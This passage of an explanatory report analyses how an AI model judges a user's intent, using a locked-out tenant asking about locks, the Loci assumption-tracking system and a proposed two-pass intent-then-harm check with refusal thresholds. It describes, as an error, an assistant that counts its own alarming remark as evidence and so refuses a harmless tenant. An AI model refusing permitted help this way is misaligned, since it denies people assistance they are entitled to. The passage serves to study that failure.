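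Neither method has the expert that Ortega and colleagues require. The teacher is given only what the user eventually types, which is enough for a mathematics problem because the user types everything that matters, but a tenant may never state their purpose. The teacher's input also leaves out the assistant's replies, so in the tenant's case it would contain only a question about locks and the words "go on". To train fair judgments of intent, the input would have to include the offers that the user was answering.

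### Asking the user

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask. In CarryOnBench, models became far more helpful once users explained their purpose. But asking is a weak test of honesty. If 95% of harmless tenants and 90% of would-be burglars would give an innocent reason when asked, an innocent answer lowers the probability of a planned burglary only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

The user's answer can still change what the assistant should offer. A tenant who says they are locked out needs the number of a locksmith or the landlord, which is of little use to a burglar. The question should be open, such as "What are you trying to do?" If the assistant asks "Are you locked out?", a user who says yes is again accepting something the assistant suggested, in this case an excuse.

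Questions also cost the user time, so an assistant needs some way to decide which of its assumptions are worth checking. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, built a system called Loci for this. It keeps a list of what the assistant has concluded from each exchange, separate from the record of the exchange itself. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates how likely each conclusion is to be wrong:

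c(i) = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓ(i, x)]

Here x is something the user might want, and b(x) is its probability after the rejection. The function ℓ(i, x) is 1 if x fits conclusion i and 0 if it doesn't, so the score c(i) is the total probability of every x that doesn't fit conclusion i.

Suppose an assistant has concluded that a traveller wants a direct flight and wants to leave before 6 p.m., but the traveller rejects the only flight that fits. Of the other flights, eight are direct but leave later, and two leave before 6 p.m. but aren't direct. If exactly one of the assistant's conclusions is wrong, and each of these ten flights was equally likely beforehand to be the one the traveller wanted, there is an 80% chance that the mistake is about the time.

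Loci drops a conclusion that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user about one that is moderately likely to be wrong, and otherwise continues. In free-form conversations across several domains, recovering from a failure took 46% to 79% fewer extra exchanges with Loci than with the best alternative tested.

Keeping conclusions separate from the transcript is a good idea for judging intent, because the assistant could drop the conclusion "the tenant wants to break in" without forgetting what it has told the tenant. But Loci runs only when the user objects, and a tenant can't object to a suspicion that the assistant never states. Morosini and colleagues also assume that the user's confirmation is reliable, which is reasonable for flight times, but a user planning a burglary might lie about it.

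### Judging intent first, then harm

The remaining remedy is a proposal based on the argument about interventions, and none of these studies tested it. The assistant, or a separate program, would first judge intent from the user's messages, reading each one with the offer or question it answered. It would then judge harm from the full exchange and the drafted reply.

In the lock example, the first judgment would use the tenant's question, the assistant's unprompted offer and the words "go on", which put the probability of a planned burglary at 19.1%.

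The second judgment estimates how much harm the explanation would add. Call the benefit of the explanation to a harmless tenant 1, and the harm it does in a burglar's hands H. If nothing else matters, the assistant should explain when

P(harmless) × 1 > P(burglar) × H

The table gives the largest H at which it should still do so.

| What the assistant counts | Probability of a planned burglary | Explain if H is below |
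|---|---|---|
| The tenant accepted an offer | 19.1% | 4.2 |
| The same, plus the assistant's own remark | 48.6% | 1.1 |
| The tenant asked unprompted | 70.3% | 0.4 |

Suppose H is 2, because the explanation is general and easy to find elsewhere. The assistant should then give it to the tenant who accepted the offer and withhold it from the one who asked unprompted. An assistant that counted its own remark as evidence would refuse both tenants.

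If the next reply would complete a working method, H might rise to 6, and the assistant should withhold that reply from both. It can tell the tenant who accepted the offer that it went too far.

The two judgments need separate inputs, because if the model makes both in one pass over the whole transcript, the alarming remark can still influence the first. Two passes take more computing time and add some delay, so a company might run them only on sensitive subjects. A program also has to work out which offer each message answers, and it could mistake an accepted offer for a request, the same error a badly worded safety note would cause.

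As an exception, the first judgment should include an assistant's reply, marked as second-hand, if the conversation has been trimmed and that reply is the only remaining record of something the user wrote.
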